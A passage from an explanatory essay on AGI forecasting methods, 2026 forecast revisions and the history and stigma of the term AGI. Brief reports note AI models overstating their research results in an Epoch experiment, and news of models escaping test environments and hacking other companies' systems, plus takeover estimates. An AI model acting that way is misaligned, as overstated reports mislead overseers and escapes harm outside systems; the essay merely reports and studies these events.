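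The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by asking a standing panel of experts about more specific events. Sarma and colleagues report that in the first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century". The panel split over whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%.

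Ten months later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) already listed Millennium Problems among the things AI could solve. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best known of the seven, followed in November 2026, also with the help of AI. One such event can't show that 30% was a foolish estimate, since events with a 30% chance often happen. But the question had a clear answer, and it arrived well over a decade before the deadline. A panel's record on many questions like this one can show which of its members to trust, but nobody has such a record for AGI itself.

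### Markets, models and trend lines

Unlike surveys, forecasting websites score people's predictions. On Metaculus, users give probabilities, which the site combines, and earn points when they turn out to be right. The site's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Its forecasts change with the news much faster than the results of occasional surveys, and its users have a good record on short, well-specified questions.

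A forecasting website has to define AGI exactly so that it can score forecasts. It might require a system to pass a list of tests, which is easier than matching people at everything, so its dates tend to be earlier than those from surveys. Real-money markets attract few bettors because few people want to tie up their savings in a 20-year bet, so someone with a stake in an AI company could move the price with little money. Skill at short-term forecasting also may not carry over to long-term questions. In one tournament on existential risk, specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on political and economic questions, still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion.

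In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation the human brain performs, how much computing power a company might need to train a machine of similar ability, and when somebody could afford it. Cotra's median date was around 2050. Later analyses that accounted for faster growth in computing and better algorithms moved the date to around 2030.

Estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude. The computing power behind leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, developers would make up for a thousandfold underestimate in a little over four years. But spending can't grow that fast forever, and if growth in computing power slowed to a doubling every two years, it would take them 20 years. Forecasting AGI from these estimates also requires assuming that a machine with a brain's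 worth of computation would be as capable as a person, which nobody has demonstrated.

Some forecasters extend a trend in what AI can do instead of comparing it with the brain. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human professional. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. A 40-hour week is about eight times as long, or three doublings, so at that rate models would reach week-long tasks about 21 months later, in August 2027. If the doubling time fell to four months, they would reach them by the end of 2026.

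That calculation gives a date for week-long software tasks, but a forecaster still has to decide how long a task AGI should be able to do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, once used time horizons to predict an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in this approach. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the trend will speed up, and different assumptions lead to very different dates.

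By early 2026 all these methods were giving earlier dates than before. Sarma and colleagues consider this shift more reliable than any of the dates, although the methods are less independent than they look. Forecasters read the same news and often know one another. Spending by technology companies isn't independent evidence either, because the firms that invest most also make some of the boldest predictions, and some may invest mainly because they fear a rival will reach AGI first.

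### What AI systems have done

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, have a short useful life. In 2020, when researchers introduced MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, the best model scored about 44% and human experts about 90%. By 2024 several models scored over 86%, and researchers could no longer use the test to tell them apart. Parts of it were probably in some models' training data. In one experiment, researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time.

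AI models have recently improved sharply in mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too high for it to measure further progress.

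FrontierMath drew controversy because OpenAI had paid for the original benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which contributing mathematicians learned only when the company announced a model's score. But access to solutions can't explain success on problems that nobody had solved. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs, which Aaronson described in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, come with versions that a computer can check.

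These results show that AI can do original work at the top of at least one demanding field. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check each proof, so a model can try thousands of times. Even in mathematics, more output may not bring more understanding. The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote in *The End of Mathematics* (2026) that a "massive explosion of mathematical outputs" had begun. He also imagined, without predicting it, a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls.

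AI research is harder to check, and it matters more for forecasts, because an AI that could do it might speed up its own development. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call the difference between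 AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work a "growing chasm".

A single test on two models is weak evidence, and stronger models exist. But the test is closer to an AI researcher's work than a mathematics exam is. It suggests that in autumn 2026, models could do a great deal of research work and still have trouble coming up with the important idea.

Evidence from inside OpenAI, however, suggests that AI progress has sped up. In November 2026 the company published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

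This was surprising because the standard "scaling laws" would lead one to expect progress to slow down. Under these laws, multiplying computing power by a given factor reduces loss by a fixed fraction. If ten times the computing power cuts loss by 11%, loss falls from 1.00 to 0.89, then to about 0.79, then to about 0.70. Each improvement is smaller than the one before and requires ten times as much computing power. OpenAI must have found better methods, or much more computing power, or both. But nobody can reliably predict from loss how well a model can run a laboratory or plan a project, and METR's calculation doesn't include a date for AGI.

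Some people conclude from results like these that AGI is already here. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued this in Nature early in 2026, before the year's most striking results. If they are right, forecasts of when AGI will arrive are out of date. Critics objected that they judged intelligence by performance alone and set aside the need for a body. The claim is also hard to judge because AI systems' abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that exceeds people in 80% of areas may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which areas remain. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, rejects the question and calls AGI a convenient fiction, according to NYU's *AGI's ETA*.

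### Forecasts in November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its median estimates were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his estimate to about 2030. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of the Automated Coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

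The biggest revision came in November, after METR had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

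They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task. They reached these views partly by comparing several methods:

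| Method | What it extends into the future | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent gains in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per unit of ability | The extra speed-up from each point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
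| Tom Davidson's simple model | AI improving its own software in a feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 |

Nearly all of the six methods give 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of them depend on the recent speed-up at one company. If METR's estimate is too high, those methods will all be wrong. The February 2027 date also comes from keeping only the simulations in which AI is already speeding up research by the right amount. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

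Workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial of tools that are now well out of date, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the reports behind one of their methods may be too optimistic. They published quickly because of the subject's urgency, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had failed.

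Other forecasters changed their minds in the same month. Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

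Patel argues that AI improves quickly wherever a computer can check its work, and that much of AI research is like this. A reader who used AI every day at work objected that they had seen no such improvement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that current models can't automate white-collar work in general because they lack a basic ability to learn on the job. The forecast depends on AI first becoming good at AI research and acquiring the missing abilities as a result. Epoch's experiment is a reason to doubt the first step, while OpenAI's loss figures and METR's report from Anthropic are reasons to take it seriously.

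Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo does. In a conversation between the two that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both men thought even a 20% chance was high enough to require a plan.

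Forecasts of 2027 and 2040 differ partly because they refer to different milestones. A company could have an AI that does research better than its staff long before anybody builds enough robots to replace plumbers. Factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity. Software spreads faster, and a very capable AI might help businesses adopt it, but somebody still has to build the robots and change the regulations. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

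### Why long-range forecasts fail

AI researchers have often made confident predictions that proved wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists these and many others. It collects only failures and forecasts that are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters are right. A better guide is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions, which found that expert forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past forecasts that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put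 AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast.

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that these failures aren't mainly technical. Anyone predicting AGI far in advance must assume that intelligence doesn't require biology, that past trends are a guide to the distant future, and that technology will keep accelerating. Knowing how a language model works doesn't show whether these assumptions are true. Their earliest example is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in the 1900s that coal production kept doubling. He turned this into a "Law of Acceleration", extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

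The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of this argument. He accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He therefore expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks progress as a whole will also follow an S-curve.

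S-curves and exponential curves are hard to distinguish from early data. In the usual equation for an S-curve, a quantity *x* with a ceiling *K* grows at the proportional rate *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *r* is the initial rate. An exponential curve keeps growing at *r*. When *x* reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the S-curve's rate is only 10% lower than the exponential's, which is easy to miss in untidy data. The rate is 50% lower at half the ceiling, but forecasters have already made their predictions by then.

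Forecasts that assume a ceiling can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Fisher and Severini conclude that sceptics must justify their choice of curve as much as enthusiasts do. They also describe economic research suggesting that ideas are getting harder to find, with research productivity halving about every 13 years. If something similar happens in AI, even a large number of automated researchers might make slow progress.

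Their criticism applies less to the forecasts of November 2026, because a prediction for next year requires a trend to continue for only about another year, while a prediction for 2045 requires it to survive new technologies, wars and recessions. Lifland and colleagues could still be wrong, but probably for more ordinary reasons, such as an inflated estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic or an obstacle that shows up only when AI has to choose its own research questions.

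Forecasts can also change what happens. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth in the number of components on a chip became a target that manufacturers planned around, and Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Fisher and Severini fear a similar effect with AGI, in which companies and governments race to build it because enough of them believe it is inevitable. Predictions could instead delay AGI if governments respond to them by slowing development, and a forecast that proved wrong for that reason would not have been foolish.

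The recent forecasting record is better than the historical one, although people disagree about how much better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and only company leaders had overestimated it. According to Todd, a forecaster would have done well by expecting what those leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. The results reflect well on Todd's March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although Todd's own forecasts were also too low.

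AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable to the optimists. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by August 2026, only one had come true, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed, as did Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and counts a forecast as a miss even if the event happens a few months late, whereas Todd gives credit for being nearly right. On both accounts, company leaders tended to predict developments too early, which is a smaller error than predicting developments that never happen.

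### What is still speculative

A few years ago, almost everything people said about AGI could fairly be called speculative. The claim that AI can make original discoveries in mathematics no longer is, because people can now check it. The claim that AI will soon take over AI research is less speculative than it was, since there is evidence on both sides, though much of it comes from inside two companies. Confident predictions that machines will do every job by a particular year are still speculative. One survey gives 2047 or 2116 depending on the wording, so it is weak support for either date.

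Researchers who call AGI speculative should therefore say which of these claims they mean and, ideally, what would change their minds. Aaronson recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to worry was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the great problems of mathematics. He complains that when those things happened, many people simply chose a new test. Sarma and colleagues suggest two results that should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI finishing several-week software projects on its own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Writing down such a test, or a date, in advance makes it harder to change later.

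## Researchers' accounts of the stigma attached to AGI

Twenty years ago, AI researchers who predicted that machines would become as capable as people could expect colleagues to laugh at them. Some researchers now report that doubting this prediction also causes trouble. Both claims rest mostly on people's own accounts. Much of this evidence concerns vocabulary, because researchers who feared ridicule looked for safer terms.

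### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races that focuses mainly on the dangers of molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things, including copies of themselves. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate and that fully automated arms factories would end it. A country with such factories could double its arsenal repeatedly in a short time, so each rival would feel pressure to start building first. He also expected wage labour to disappear and thought the world would ultimately need an integrated international security system.

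Gubrud was doing what people would now call AI governance research, and he knew that he risked sounding like a novelist. He called future weapons "fertile ground for fantasy" and rejected one popular idea, a germ that kills only people with certain genes, because it would endanger its makers and be useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting.

The term spread through people who hadn't read Gubrud. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel knew it was "too controversial". He doesn't say why, though the title implied that other AI wasn't real. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the phrase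 but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

Goertzel also avoided "strong AI", the term Ray Kurzweil used, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for a different idea, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor" that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But Goertzel conceded that no real system would ever be totally general. Years later, LeCun and his co-authors made the same point to argue against AGI as a goal.

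Legg later said that he hadn't had an especially clear definition of AGI and had thought of it as a field of study, not a thing somebody would build. Two editors chose the term for a book title, so senators and investors will have difficulty using it to judge whether a company has achieved AGI.

### Eye-rolling and its costs

The term "AGI" was meant to cause less offence than "Real AI", but it soon had a bad reputation of its own. In Heaven (2025), *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Legg recalls that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". When he and his colleagues started DeepMind in 2010, they still met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Heaven that AGI used to be a dirty word. Andrew Ng, who founded the research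 team Google Brain, said he had thought it was loony.

Katja Grace, who leads the large surveys of AI researchers, had likewise assumed that people who hoped "to be taken seriously in public" should avoid the word "superintelligence." She then noticed technology executives announcing plans to build superintelligence.

These people worked in different organisations and had different opinions of AGI, so their agreement is fair evidence that mockery was common. It is much weaker evidence that the mockery did lasting harm, since none of them describes losing a job, a grant or a publication over AGI. Legg's company became part of Google. Goertzel helped set up an annual AGI conference in 2008, often timed to coincide with mainstream ones, and says more students came each year.

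Ng may have respected the goal of AGI and thought it "loony" only to promise quick success, though the one-word recollection is too brief to show whether he meant this. In an open letter to readers of his newsletter, he called AGI one of the grandest challenges of our time. He had helped to organise a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, nearly 17 years earlier. He wrote that the subject was controversial then and still is.

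Legg was describing events from 10 to 20 years earlier. Accounts of this period differ even on simple facts. Goertzel says his book was published in 2005, while Heaven's article implies 2007. The mood at a conference is harder to remember accurately than a publication date, and founders have a reason to remember ridicule, since it makes their later success look more impressive.

A bigger problem is that Heaven's sources are people who stayed in AI and became prominent. Such an article is unlikely to include a student who gave up on AGI because a supervisor mocked it, or someone who studied it for 20 years without anybody objecting. The accounts could therefore understate how much damage the ridicule did, or overstate how common it was.

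Goertzel attributes the change in attitudes to the conference, DeepMind's use of the term, and early enthusiasts' contact with rich investors such as Peter Thiel. He also thinks Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped give AGI a "stamp of acceptability". Most of these explanations concern prestige and money, which provide little evidence about whether AGI is possible. But Goertzel also recalls that AGI began to seem more plausible in 2023, when language models worked better than researchers had expected.

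By 2025, established scholars of war and peace were writing about AGI under that name. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, covers the subject of Gubrud's paper from 28 years earlier. Its contributors include James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war. Goertzel told Heaven, half-jokingly, that working on AGI was now what "your grandma tells you to do to get a job".

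### "Transformative AI"

While AGI was still becoming respectable, researchers who wanted to discuss very powerful AI tried other names, including "human-level AI", the surveys' "high-level machine intelligence", and "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019, later revised), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued that scholars should prefer this term to AGI.

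Their main reason, rather than embarrassment, was that terms like AGI direct attention to machines that resemble people, while AI could change society enormously without resembling anyone. A researcher watching only for AGI would miss a program that could do nothing except locate submarines, even though it would stop navies from hiding nuclear missiles at sea and force governments to rethink deterrence.

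But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found the existing definitions of "transformative" too vague. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but left "radical" undefined. Another covered everything between a narrow task and superintelligence. Two, including Karnofsky's, compared AI with the industrial revolution but gave no way to tell whether a change was comparable. Meanwhile, consultants and the White House were saying that AI was already transforming business.

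To sharpen the term, the two authors turned to economic history. They argue that transformative technologies all cause "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even if it had the will, knowledge and resources. Getting rid of electricity, for example, would now probably kill a great many people by disrupting health care and trade. Such changes differ in breadth, meaning how many parts of life they affect, and in extremity, meaning how large they are for their time. Nuclear weapons transformed war but left most of daily life alone. Electricity changed almost everything, though in the authors' view it didn't alter long-run measures of wealth and health as drastically as the industrial revolution did. They use these differences to define three levels:

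| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, but mostly in one area, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons' effect on warfare | Mass surveillance, autonomous weapons |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Better language models, or systems that learn to make decisions from stored data |
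| Radically transformative AI | Also extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks or automate much of science |

Narrow programs could together reach the top level by replacing most workers, even if none had general intelligence. AI also doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask whether radical change could come without smaller changes first, in which case governments would get little warning.

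The scheme makes discussion more precise. If one official has nuclear weapons in mind and another has electricity, they can discover that they mean different things by "transformative". But the definitions are still somewhat vague, because they cover any AI with the "potential" to cause these changes, and nobody can measure that potential in advance. The paper concedes that claims about which developments would lead to which level are likely to be highly subjective.

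Their emphasis on irreversibility also affects what researchers study. In a footnote, they exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems because they think society can reverse it to a significant degree. But that may not undo the harm to someone the police arrest because of a faulty face match. Researchers who think governance should begin with present harms could fairly object that this definition sets priorities before anyone has debated them.

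Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also hoped the term "transformative AI" would be easier to accept. They wrote that many people think radically transformative AI is hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible, and that the term therefore offers "a more widely acceptable alternative" for a broader community of scholars. They cite a survey on how far off people think such AI is, but no evidence that scholars respond better to the new term. Other authors had adopted it, which shows that it appealed to people who already took the subject seriously.

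The case that the term "transformative AI" improved precision is stronger than the case that it reduced ridicule. The term probably did make some conversations easier, because few people ridicule a comparison with electricity. But a researcher who expects the top level, "radically transformative AI", still has to say that machines may soon do most jobs, and a listener who found that absurd under the name AGI is unlikely to change their mind because the name is different.

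### The charge of science fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, described the public reaction to Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, a news agency report. Talk of super-AI, he said, "does instantly create this sort of immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. He was describing the difficulty of explaining the subject to politicians and the public, and he thought the reaction was a mistake. If there were a chance that aliens would arrive by 2030, he said, people would put some time into planning for it. (Narayanan and Kapoor used aliens to make the opposite point, that governments can't plan for every imaginable disaster.)

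People who compare AGI to science fiction may be reacting to a real fault in a forecast or only to its resemblance to a film.

Jon Lindsay, who studies security at Georgia Tech, calls the *AI 2027* scenario "speculative science fiction" in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that the scenario's exponential curves look scientific but rest on "dubious assumptions", and that the appearance of precision helps companies and defence contractors who profit from exaggeration. This criticism is fair, since Lifland and colleagues, who worked on the scenario, later found major weaknesses in one of their own methods.

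The story form adds another problem, because details make a story more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%. Readers may remember the spies and secret meetings and forget that they are guesses. But a scenario can get many details wrong and still be right about the general direction. *AI 2027* also made checkable predictions, and its authors found that progress had been slower than in the story.

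Elsewhere in the essay, Lindsay ridicules believers who expect a machine messiah to take them up to heaven while the rest of humanity suffers a robot apocalypse. He also finds contradictions in a book on AI by Henry Kissinger and co-authors, and suggests that stories about AGI can prove anything because they begin from contradictions. But some of the claims he cites are compatible. The book says that leaders won't be able to trust their intelligence reports and that machines will kill with great precision, but a missile can be accurate even if the report that chose its target is false.

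Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He uses a demanding definition of AGI, a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, and acknowledges that a short essay can't cover the subject adequately. But he objects to false precision himself, so he should have given more support for a number so close to zero.

Heaven compares belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy theory. He argues that both kinds of believers persist after failed predictions, claim to know a hidden truth, and hope for salvation. When GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in 2025, they predicted a later date for AGI rather than doubting that it would come. Heaven also interviewed Jeremy Cohen, a scholar who had studied a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong.

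The comparison with conspiracy theories is useful where it identifies claims that no evidence could count against. But a forecaster who moves a date later after a disappointing product is responding to evidence, which the immortality group never did. Forecasters have since moved their dates both earlier and later. AI companies also announce their plan to build AGI on their websites, whereas conspirators usually keep their plans secret. Heaven grants that the analogy is imperfect and says he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's "often jaw-dropping results".

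In the article, Goertzel mentions an event he had attended on AI consciousness and parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy. "That's where AGI was 20 years ago," he says, meaning that everyone thinks it's crazy. If people once thought equally badly of both, and AGI now attracts much of the world's investment, then its reputation was a poor guide to its future.

Guilt by association takes other forms. A Lawfare review of a book by Adam Becker traces the hopes and fears about AI to Kurzweil, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanna and Bender connect AGI with followers of "fringe ideologies". *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), by the artist and scholar Dejan Grba, makes some real objections, such as that Bostrom describes what a superintelligence might do without explaining how it would come into existence. Grba also makes much weaker complaints,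 that many science-fiction writers produce "kitschy" prose, which has no bearing on AGI, and that technologists who love the genre may lack emotional maturity.

The origin of an idea matters when people offer its popularity as evidence. If engineers believe in AGI mainly because they all read the same novels, their agreement adds little. But the idea's origin can't settle whether AGI is possible. H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* inspired Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, but nobody has built the time machine Wells described in another novel.

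Some critics also argue against an unusually strange version of AGI. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, compares belief in AGI to a cult and describes AGI as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". Neither OpenAI's charter nor the ten-part scale of Hendrycks and colleagues requires AGI to have any of these traits.

Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, treats the link with fiction as a subject for study in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His October column opens with news that AI models had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems, so he isn't calling the dangers imaginary. He argues that stories about AI influence the machines, because language models learn from text that includes those stories. Anthropic has used this influence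 deliberately. Kutasov and colleagues at the company reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training older models on stories of well-behaved AIs helped to reduce misbehaviour.

Finn is as suspicious of companies as Lindsay is. He notices that they call AI extremely dangerous but insist that they must build it themselves, and quickly. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls the threat to humanity a story that the industry has imposed. But several people who warn of this threat also want the companies to stop. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Heaven that the industry was on track to build AI that kills everybody and should stop immediately.

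### Pressure on sceptics

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who looks for the ways AI fails, reports the opposite. He compares attending a conference on the dangers of AGI to attending a service for someone else's religion. In the policy and legal discussions he has joined, people who raise doubts about AGI apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they aren't. Doing so, he writes, "seems to buy credibility" by showing loyalty to the group. In his account, anyone who wants participants to acknowledge that AGI is implausible risks seeming unhelpful.

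He describes the AI risk community as well-meaning experts, not frauds, and says that many of them know AGI is speculative. He objects partly to their vocabulary. Terms such as "safety" and "responsibility" let believers and doubters work together, but in his view they were developed by people who thought AGI was inevitable. Someone who prefers to talk about the power of AI companies sounds "political", and using unfamiliar terms marks the speaker as an outsider. If he is right, the vocabulary that protects some researchers from ridicule can make it harder for others to raise their concerns.

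Salvaggio called the evidence that AI was heading towards AGI "flimsy" in October 2025, and the results of 2026 have made that claim harder to defend. His account of how people behave in meetings doesn't depend on it, but people apologise for objections in all sorts of meetings. To show that doubts about AGI carry a special penalty, he would need to compare how they and other unwelcome opinions are received in the same meetings. Legg's recollections have the same gap, since nobody recorded how often the same audiences rolled their eyes at other ambitious ideas.

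Arguments about who was silencing whom intensified in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *The AGI Inquisition*, posted on 9 September, Monroe (2026), a blogger hostile to the industry, reported that critics including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij faced increasing online attacks, many of them misogynistic. The post directs readers to the women's social media accounts for examples, which can show that the abuse is real but not that it is growing or that AGI's supporters get less of it. Monroe also writes that companies had "surely" orchestrated some of the attacks, but this appears to be a guess.

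Five days later, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). "Denier" recalls disputes about climate change and implies that a doubter is refusing to look at the evidence. Krueger had made a similar charge when Heaven suggested that belief in AGI was an article of faith, replying that the faith lay in thinking AGI would not come. In her article about a cult, published three days after Futrelle's, Maréchal complained that once-fringe conclusions had become "settled fact" in mainstream discussion. In little more than a week, writers had accused both believers and doubters of ignoring reality.

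These accounts don't show that the stigma has simply moved from believers to sceptics, because Legg and Salvaggio were describing different audiences as well as different decades. Legg was remembering general AI conferences, while Salvaggio was describing policy discussions, some of them at events about AGI. Even accounts from 2025 disagree about how politicians respond. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that sounding like science fiction put them off. Salvaggio thought that advocates who warned of human extinction persuaded lawmakers better than sceptics did, because decades of science fiction had prepared people to believe them. Both could be right, since a familiar story might persuade some politicians and embarrass others.

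## How governments and laws name advanced AI

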